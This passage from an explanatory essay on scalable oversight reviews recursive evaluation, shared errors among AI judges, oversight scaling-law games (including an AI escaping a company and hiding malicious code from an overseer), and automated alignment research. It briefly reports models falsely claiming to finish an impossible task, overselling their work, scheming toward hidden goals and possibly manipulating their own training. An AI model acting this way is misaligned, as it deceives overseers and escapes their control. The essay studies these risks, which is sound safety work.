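Even if each level catches some of the errors from the level below, it can add new ones. A simple illustration shows when another level helps. Let *e*₀ be the error rate of the base judgement and *e*ₖ the error rate after *k* levels, with

*e*ₖ = *a* · *e*ₖ₋₁ + *b*.

The number *a* measures how strongly errors carry over from one level to the next, and *b* is the rate of new errors. Suppose a verdict rests on five answers from the level below, any of which could spoil it, and the reviewer overlooks one wrong answer in ten. Then *a* is about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With twelve such answers, *a* is about 1.2. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate limits a similar quantity, which is how much errors in the parts affect the whole.

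The table starts from a base error of 10% and adds 2% of new errors at each level. All the numbers are invented.

| | Base judgement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 10% | 7% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4% |
| *a* = 0.9 | 10% | 11% | 11.9% | 12.7% | 20% |
| *a* = 1.2 | 10% | 14% | 18.8% | 24.6% | Keeps growing |
| *a* = 0.5, plus a shared blind spot on 3% of questions | 12.7% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 6.9% |

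When *a* is below 1, the error rate settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.5, that is 2%/0.5, or 4%. In the row for *a* = 0.9, the error rate rises because each level catches some of the errors it receives but adds more new ones. With these starting numbers, another level helps only if *a* is below 0.8. When *a* is above 1, the error rate grows until the formula, which suits only small error rates, no longer applies.

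The last row assumes that every level gives the same wrong answer on 3% of questions, and that the formula applies to the other 97%. The total error rate cannot fall below 3%, even if the levels make no other errors, because they can correct a mistake only if at least one of them would recognise it.

The model also helps answer the objection that the subquestions are still fuzzy, because a fuzzy subquestion can still be easier to judge. In the first row, people get one base judgement in ten wrong, but the final verdict is wrong only 4% of the time. If the supervisor would misjudge 40% of whole reports without help, even the row with *a* = 1.2 is a large improvement, with an error rate of 25% after three levels. Critics of recursive evaluation therefore have to show that the subquestions aren't easier, that errors grow too fast from one level to the next, or that the levels share a large blind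 spot.

### How much AI judges share their mistakes

The size of the shared blind spot depends partly on how similar the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answer beyond what their accuracy would predict. A shared wrong answer counts as similarity, but two different wrong answers don't. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

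The same team had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this is legitimate, since a good model will resemble a good judge. But a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so judges seem to approve mistakes that they would make themselves. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

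Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they can't establish from correlations what causes the favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of questions and their errors have that correlation, the second is also wrong on about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were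 independent. A second judge from another company would then miss most of the errors it was meant to catch.

Six leading models together were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small, weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the eleven were right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the eleven did better than those three, 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker judges may notice what stronger ones miss, but they also make many mistakes of their own. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors the judges share, which again requires someone to supply the right answers.

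Judges that work in different ways can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any reasoning. When language models judged the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, they repeated its answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated it about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but because the judges shared errors, it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human labels to decide which cases to send.

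Some blind spots come from habit rather than missing knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, although they correct errors from elsewhere. This blind spot averaged 64.5% by the benchmark's measure. Making the models produce a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89.3% on average, without further training. Changing the prompt might therefore expose errors that extra levels of evaluation with the same prompt would miss, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the models has.

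### Overseeing stronger systems step by step

Recursive evaluation can also run from one generation of models to the next. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In one game, the opponent hides malicious behaviour in a program. In another, it plays an AI system trying to escape from a company. The other two are debate, where the overseer is the judge, and the party game Mafia. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, using the chess system in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A player with a 400-point lead therefore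 wins about 91% of the time.

Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the system to oversee is 400 points stronger than the overseer. Direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With an intermediate model 200 points stronger than the overseer, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time. Now suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game at equal general ability. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. Extra steps help only if the overseer has a large enough advantage in each one, and even then too many steps reduce the chance of success.

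Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With the best number of steps, it would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% with malicious code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is no better than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. More encouragingly, as models became more capable, they got better at judging debates about common misconceptions but no better at misleading the judge.

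These estimates are rough. The researchers played out only single steps and multiplied the results, although in practice one step can affect the next, compounding errors or partly cancelling them. They also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and measured general ability by ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard. In the escape game, a Gemini model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the estimate for that game depends on another model's judgement.

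### The argument from cost

Many of these difficulties matter most when an AI system takes actions nobody could understand. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper on iterated amplification, thinks this situation receives too much attention. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central use of oversight methods is on systems that take a great many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time. A developer can't spend that long on every action, so the aim is better oversight for the same amount of human time.

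Suppose an AI system submits 10,000 changes to a company's software, and an experienced engineer needs eight hours to review each one properly, or 80,000 hours in total. If an AI assistant lets the engineer reach the same verdict in twenty minutes, the total falls to about 3,300 hours. The engineer still makes the same base judgements. By the test, the assistant has reduced the need for an oracle, and on this view that is most of what anyone should want.

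Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. A project could probably understand any one of their dangerous actions by spending its whole budget on that action, but it will have to divide the budget among many actions. If larger models learn more from each example, developers might do better by buying far fewer labels and spending much more on each. He also points out that verdicts can arrive too late, leaving an AI agent waiting for permission to act or letting training continue without them.

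A commenter who agrees cites doubly-efficient debate as the purest case of oversight limited only by resources, and obfuscated arguments as a case where other difficulties return. The argument also assumes that reviewers reach the right verdict when they have enough time. This is plausible for most software changes, but less so where experts share a mistaken assumption, as physicists once did about the aether, because a label that took longer to produce would contain the same mistake.

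### Considered judgement as the standard

A more radical reply changes what counts as the right answer. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a person who has a few days to answer a question and can consult an oracle. She can ask it any other question, and it immediately returns her own considered judgement, which is what she would have said after a few days with that question and the same oracle.

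Let *J* stand for the oracle's answers and *R*[*J*] for the answers she gives with its help. Her considered judgement is a *J* for which

*J* = *R*[*J*],

so further reflection changes nothing. Christiano uses a theorem about fixed points to show that at least one such *J* exists if answers can be random. He later called a version of this process HCH, for *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), in which a person consults a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. He considered it the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgement, though one with plenty of problems.

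Chess shows why recursive evaluation is attractive, because the ability to recognise checkmate, which a beginner has, is enough for perfect play. To find out whether White can force a win, the person asks the oracle about the position after each possible move. The questions continue down to positions where the game is over, and there she only has to judge whether the position is checkmate.

Christiano doubts that every subject works like this. A four-year-old with the same oracle would have no sensible opinions on political economy, because a child doesn't know which questions to ask. An adult might be in the same position relative to some wiser being. He also considers an answer that makes anyone who reads it repeat that answer to every question, which would satisfy the equation but be useless. The commenter cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them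 weird. Christiano compares the problem to computing with faulty parts, where a step meant to correct errors must remove more of them than it adds, the same condition as in the illustration with *a* and *b*.

The definition suits questions that may have no answer apart from people's considered judgement, such as which of two replies is less offensive. A model's hidden goals are different, because they don't depend on what anyone would conclude. Christiano makes a similar point about the weight of Mars, which nobody can work out by reflection without enough evidence.

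Even for offensiveness, nobody can carry out the full process, so developers would have to train a model to predict its results. Christiano points out that if the training questions are random strings, almost all will be meaningless, and a model could be right on 99.999% of them but wrong on every question that makes sense. He proposes training the model on the kinds of question that people ask while answering other questions. The hard judgement then moves to whether the model accurately predicts idealised deliberation, but people can compare its predictions only with deliberation they can carry out.

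### What three philosophical problems add

If every reason needs a further reason, a chain of reasons must continue forever, return to its starting point or stop. Philosophers call this the regress of justification, and it applies to people and proof checkers as much as to AI judges. Ending in a judgement is therefore no objection to recursive evaluation. Its value depends on whether people make that judgement more reliably than the one they started with.

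The sociologist Harry Collins described a more specific problem, the experimenters' regress, in his work on the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported signals that other groups couldn't find. A good detector was one that gave the right result, but physicists disagreed about what the right result was. They could test a detector by feeding it artificial pulses, but then they had to assume that it would respond to real waves in the same way. Testing an AI judge on mathematics requires a similar assumption if its real work will be to assess safety, and better scores in mathematics do not make that assumption more reliable.

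Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. His suggestions include looking at how the two argue, what interests they have, how often they have been right and what other experts think. He adds that extra experts help little if they would agree with a leader whether or not the leader was right. This applies to the AI judges that repeat one another's mistakes. Goldman also explains how a novice can check an expert without learning the subject. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still go outside at the predicted time and see whether there is an eclipse.

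## Substitutes for an oracle

Few answers from AI systems can be checked as simply as a predicted eclipse, which only requires waiting. A supervisor can still compare answers with one another, ask a second model, use experts who know only part of the answer, or train the model on other tasks that do have an oracle. Each of these methods catches some errors but relies on assumptions that need to be justified.

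### Checking answers against each other

Suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits and nobody has a table that precise to check it against. A tester can still use the fact that sin *x* = sin(π − *x*). She runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, and if the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong. T. Y. Chen introduced this technique, *metamorphic testing*, in 1998. It checks a relation that must hold between the outputs of several runs if the program is correct. On a hotel booking website, for example, adding a price limit to a search should never produce new results.

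The sine check catches a program that treats radians as degrees, because that program returns about 0.0215 for the first input and 0.0333 for the second. The check misses a program that always returns 0 and one that always returns twice the sine. A second relation, sin²*x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, catches both of those, but a program that gets the sign of every sine wrong still passes both checks. The simplest way to catch that one is to compare its output with a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, which amounts to using an answer key with one entry.

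Language models' answers have to satisfy similar relations. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and a judge that prefers response A to response B shouldn't prefer B to A when someone swaps their order. A violation proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. But a judge that calls every answer wrong passes the first check, and a judge that always picks the worse response passes the second.

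People can be consistent and wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions, where guessing would give 50%. Similarly, a safety report may assume throughout that good behaviour in English carries over to every language, and contain no contradictions even if that assumption is false.

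### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues combined consistency with a stronger requirement. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), uses a pretrained model to label a set of questions without any human labels. It searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

Here *I*(*D*) counts contradictions between labels, and the constant α balances the two terms. To calculate *P*(*D*), the method takes each question in turn, shows the model the labels for all the other questions, and records the log of the probability that the model gives to the missing label. *P*(*D*) is the sum of these logs. It is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as "true" for correct sums and "false" for incorrect ones.

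The labels would also be easy to predict if every question had the same one, so the researchers added *I*(*D*) to prevent uniform labels. For mathematics, their rule is that two different answers can't both be true. Marking every answer true would break this rule, but marking every answer false would not, so avoiding all-false labels depends on the model and the search.

The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start.

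The researchers tested ICM with Llama 3 models. Its labels worked as well as correct ones for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They worked better than crowd workers' labels for comparing chatbot answers. On the blog posts, ICM reached 80% accuracy, which matched training on correct labels and was 20 percentage points higher than people's accuracy. The researchers found these results hard to believe, so they repeated the experiment on a file without labels. One of them also replicated the findings independently with a different model and different code.

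They also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model and trained an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 against it. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude Opus 4, so they measure agreement with another proxy.

ICM fails when people want something the model has no reason to guess. The researchers made pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that produced the data. It also describes the full training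 pipeline as semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

Oversight is hardest when a model represents both what is true and what well-informed people would say. Labels based on either could predict one another, and the two sets would differ only where those people are wrong. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because ICM found the right answers even though many people hold the misconceptions it covers. But many writers have corrected those misconceptions, so the pretraining text probably contains the corrections, whereas it can't contain corrections of mistakes that every expert still makes.

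### Paying people to agree

Economists have studied a similar idea for human raters, called *peer prediction*. A rater's pay depends on how well her reports match or predict those of other raters, so the person paying doesn't need to know the right answers. One simple version pays two raters for how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions agree. Raters who always say "yes" earn nothing, because both rates are 100%.

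Suppose two raters judge whether response A is better than response B. The right answer is "yes" half the time, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of shared questions and on 50% of unrelated ones. If their reward is the difference between these two rates, honest work earns them 0.18 per question. If both instead say "yes" whenever A is longer, which is half the time, they agree on every shared question and still on 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5.

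Peer prediction therefore works only if raters don't all base their ratings on something easier to see than the truth. AI judges with similar training could all rate answers by length without communicating.

### When a second model finds an answer surprising

A model's own uncertainty can't reveal an error that the model is sure about. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* therefore has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how improbable that model finds it. If the answer has *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the score is

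exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*).

A one-token answer with a probability of 1/500 scores 500. In the paper's example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, with an OLMo model answering and a Llama model reading, the average score was 154 times as high when only the OLMo model was wrong as when both were right.

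The table compares this signal with four others. Each number is the chance that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading it | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
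| Second model's verdict when asked if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| How much the first model's answers vary over ten attempts | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The first three signals take little compute because the second model only has to read. In mathematics, having the second model solve the problem itself was far more useful. Asking it directly whether the answer was right hardly helped, though these models had at most 8 billion parameters and larger ones may judge better. Repeated attempts by the first model worked best on trivia without a source text, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact produces a different answer each time.

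These signals stop being useful when both models make the same mistake. When a Qwen model read a Mistral model's answers to TriviaQA questions, and the two were almost equally accurate, the surprise signal fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the Mistral model's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Unusual wording can also make a correct answer look suspicious.

In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The paper doesn't directly test the opposite case, in which people supervise a system more capable than they are.

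### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements, which it calls *complementary labels*.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one answer at random and ask its specialist whether it is right. If she says no, they have a complementary label.

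A model that answers correctly never picks the option she ruled out. A model that answers wrongly picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because it is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2).

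Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate requires 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, which matched the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average estimate was within a point of the answer key's figure, but the estimates from the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

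Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a language model. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the researchers generated all the complementary labels from answer keys, so the results don't show how well real specialists would do.

Even a few mistakes by specialists can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a model is right on 90% of four-option questions, and 5% of the complementary labels wrongly rule out the correct answer. The formula then gives 77%, because it multiplies each such mistake by three. The option also has to be chosen at random. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they would probably start with the silliest options, which the model also avoids, and the estimate would be too high.

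The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions have such a list, such as where a software bug is, which can be answered by asking each team whether the bug is in its component. For a safety report, someone would first have to list every explanation for the model's good behaviour, and a specialist can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

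### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers know what an evaluator gets wrong, they may be able to correct her feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the simulated hand that hovered near a ball and only seemed to grasp it. If the evaluator praised the hand because she thought it was holding the ball, her praise is evidence that she values grasping, so training should reward grasping instead of hovering.

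One approach describes an output by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. The evaluator's score for an output is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes each one is present times how much she values it. If developers know her beliefs and her scores, they can try to solve for her values, then apply those values to the features that are really there.

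Here is an invented example based on one of theirs. An evaluator gives 5 to program A, which works and is secure. She also gives 5 to program B, which works but has a security hole that she misses. A developer who assumes she saw the hole will conclude that it makes no difference to her. If the developer knows she missed it, he can conclude only that she values working code at 5, and her view of security holes is still unknown. She then gives −3 to program C, which works but has a hole that she spots. Since working code is worth 5 to her, a hole must be worth −8, and the developer can correct B's score from 5 to −3.

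The correction needs cases like C, so the evaluator has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. It also needs a correct account of her beliefs, because her score depends on both what she believes and what she values, and the developer sees only the score. She might have noticed the hole in B and given it 5 anyway because she thought it harmless, perhaps because the program runs only on her own computer. A developer who wrongly assumes that she missed it will penalise something she accepts. If the developer instead assumes that she noticed a hole she missed, training can reward insecure code. More scores of the same kind may not show whether she missed the hole or accepted it.

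The developer also has to know that B has a hole. The method works out what people value, so the developer needs another way to establish what the AI system did.

Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if the feedback still leaves only one possible answer. They suggest using a capable AI model's internal features to describe what is really there. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, developers might tell the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier version of it from training, which could have blind spots similar to the evaluator's. Lang and Forré call this imitation the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments.

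### Hoping that skill carries over

A developer can also train a model on tasks with an oracle and hope it improves at tasks without one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic about this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026).

Amodei bases his argument on the history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, such a model could continue the pattern with a rough linear regression, although nobody had trained it to do that. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, with developers moving from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says skill already carries over substantially from tasks with verifiable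 answers to tasks without them.

He is 90% confident that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Much of his remaining doubt is about outside shocks such as war, but some is more fundamental and concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. If models fall short on these tasks, he still expects them to master the verifiable ones and carry over many, but not all, of the skills they learn there.

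Bowkis and colleagues think existing successes on fuzzy tasks are weak evidence that skills transfer from checkable tasks such as mathematics. Models write well, but people can judge most writing reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback about writing. That training explains the skill without any transfer. Amodei's account of reinforcement learning includes such subjective rewards alongside objective ones, and this mix makes it hard to tell from finished commercial models where a skill came from.

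The evidence is better for transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. Yin and colleagues describe *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which developers train an evaluator on easy problems and use it to supervise a model on harder ones. Hase and others reported in 2024 that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. But a hard exam question usually has the same standard of correctness as an easy one, and the researchers had answer keys for both. Moving to a fuzzy task can change the standard as well as the difficulty.

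Evidence is mixed on whether training on checkable tasks transfers to work that is harder to check. OpenAI's code-trained critics also found errors in other kinds of work, but Greenblatt saw Claude models oversell their work mostly on tasks that a program can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that even on code, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of attempts.

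What a model learns from checkable tasks may not carry over to fuzzy ones, because an exact checker gives the same reward to a model that has learned to find correct answers and to one that has learned to produce whatever the checker accepts. On a fuzzy task, the first model would try to be right, while the second would try to impress the reviewer. Either model could still carry over useful habits, such as testing an idea before relying on it.

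Bowkis and colleagues' main objection is about measurement. They distinguish the *true task*, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, from a *training proxy*, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. Training on the proxy might teach a model a lot about what drives other models' behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns to predict the results of flawed tests. Nobody can directly measure how well the training transfers to the true task without a way to score that task.

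They see two ways around this. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when skills transfer, or find better ways to evaluate the true task, such as debate. The second option again requires the base judgement, although people might need it only to test the training method, not to supply every reward.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some fuzzy judgements can eventually be checked. An election forecaster may weigh evidence in ways that nobody can write down as rules, but the forecast can still be scored against the result. Developers can hide the outcomes of past events from a model and test whether training on mathematics and code has improved its forecasts. This answers part of the objection, because it measures transfer to a task that required judgement before the outcome was known.

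Bowkis and colleagues propose doing the same with research, using projects that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Questions that were fuzzy during these projects now have known results. Developers could give the model a project's early notes and code, see whether it reaches the right conclusions, and compare training proxies by how well they prepare a model for this. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so more finished projects are available for testing them. Sets of related events could also show whether a model combines correlated evidence correctly, which a score on isolated questions would not show.

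Outcomes come slowly, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that is right on 70 of 100 independent yes-or-no forecasts could have a true accuracy from about 60% to 78%. Published results can be wrong. In 1880, a model that doubted the aether would have scored lower on a test based on published physics.

For the safety report, the only known outcomes come from earlier models that were safe enough to use or whose failures people survived. A developer can use these outcomes to check how well past reports predicted those models' behaviour, but still has to judge whether the new model is similar enough for that record to apply.

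## The case of automated alignment research

Developers hope to hand that judgement, and much of the research behind it, to AI systems, mainly for speed. Carlsmith argues that finding a safe way to build AI far more capable than people may take a huge amount of difficult research. If AI systems speed up the development of new models while people do all the safety research, people will probably be too few and too slow to keep up. He therefore wants AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts and take on the rest of the work.

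Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan as a chain of models. People and an AI agent study the agent's successor, deploy it if it seems safe, and then study the next model with its help. At each step they need an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not *scheming*, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimated risk of scheming must be both low and calibrated. If developers assign a 1% risk to each of many models, about 1% of them should be scheming.

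The plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the successor safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that even if the agents aren't scheming, the assessment could convince everyone and still be badly wrong.

### Proxies and shared assumptions

The argument begins with the point that researchers have no direct measure of safety, so they must test proxies and judge how far the results carry over. For example, Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that good behaviour in a chatbot is "very little evidence" about a more capable system that works much more independently.

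For now, people make most of these judgements and choose the metrics that AI agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over both jobs. If an agent then designs a flawed measure of honesty, the flaw will affect every later study that uses the measure.

An assessment also has to combine many studies, which can be wrong for the same reason. Copies of one model share their training, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and concepts. In the paper's example, ten studies rely on the persona selection model, a theory that training selects one of many characters a model learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

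Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten studies reports "safe" with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. Each report of "safe" then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent and all ten report "safe", the odds rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A developer who started at even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

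Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell when researchers are testing it. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and if it is, each study reports "safe" with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. For a safe model, the chance of ten "safe" reports is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. For an unsafe model, it is

0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 1.08%.

The odds are now only about 10 to 1, which puts the risk at about 9%.

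| Studies, all reporting "safe" | Odds if independent | Odds if a shared assumption has a 10% chance of failing | Odds if that chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10.0 | 100 |

Ten more studies of the same kind would barely raise the odds, while evidence that cuts the assumption's chance of failing from 10% to 1% would raise them from 10:1 to 91:1. The developer should therefore spend the effort on testing the assumption.

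The problem would be hard to notice in the studies' results. If the model is unsafe, the reports of any two studies have a correlation of only about 0.06. The formula for effective votes would count the ten as 6.6 independent studies. That gives odds of just under 100 to 1, which still makes the developer far too confident. The formula describes how much an average varies, but the danger here is the rare case where every study fails at once. If the model is unsafe and all ten studies report "safe", the cause is a failed assumption 99% of the time.

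A developer might avoid combining hundreds of studies by asking an agent to pick the few that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer then has to trust the agent's choice. They also suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But some dependencies will be unknown, and dependencies can change from one model to the next. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

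Reviewers who distrust AI-written research may avoid overconfidence by discounting it. In the illustration, a reviewer who suspects a shared flaw but can't find it would be right to count the ten studies as little more than three. Her estimate would be calibrated, but she would gain much less from automation than if she could count all ten in full.

### Errors that people miss and can't safely discover later

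Human research also contains errors, but there are reasons to expect worse from AI agents. Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also write more papers than people have time to check, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

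Undetected errors do less damage in fields where later work exposes them, as happened with the theory of the aether. In alignment research, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to make these assessments reliably the first time.

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful. If a flawed evaluation ruins a training run, the company loses time and money and tries again. A flaw in the case for a model's safety may do far more harm. He takes some comfort that companies need better ways to evaluate difficult work in many fields, such as cancer research, and will invest heavily in finding them. But these methods may come too late, after companies have used AI to build much more powerful AI.

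Developers can still learn by trial and error from models too weak to cause a catastrophe. The claim that iteration fails therefore applies only to models that could do irreversible harm, and it is weaker the more the lessons from earlier models carry over to them.

### Leike's case for a human-level researcher

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is optimistic because developers have made progress on current models. His best overall measure is automated auditing, in which an AI agent puts a model in scenarios such as an imminent shutdown and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Simple fixes also had large effects. After Anthropic added some training data and prompts aimed at harmful behaviour by AI agents,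 the rate of such behaviour fell to roughly zero.

Leike says alignment is currently "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He accepts that current methods won't work the same way once people can't. He therefore proposes a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence directly, which is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its developers and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Developers can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually have solved the larger problem, such a model could solve it too.

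He also proposes making progress measurable wherever possible. Researchers already score weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered (PGR) and production models by automated auditing. For other work, they could write a rubric, have agents optimise for it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. A commenter objected that the PGR, though computable, doesn't reflect the hard problem researchers want to study. The objection has some force, since every PGR is computed on a task with an answer key.

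Some research depends on taste, such as a sense of which results are worth pursuing. Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many ideas and then filtering the findings. The models could also replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose results that were due to chance, but it wouldn't expose a mistaken assumption that every replication shares. In the illustration, twenty studies with the same flaw provide hardly more evidence than ten.

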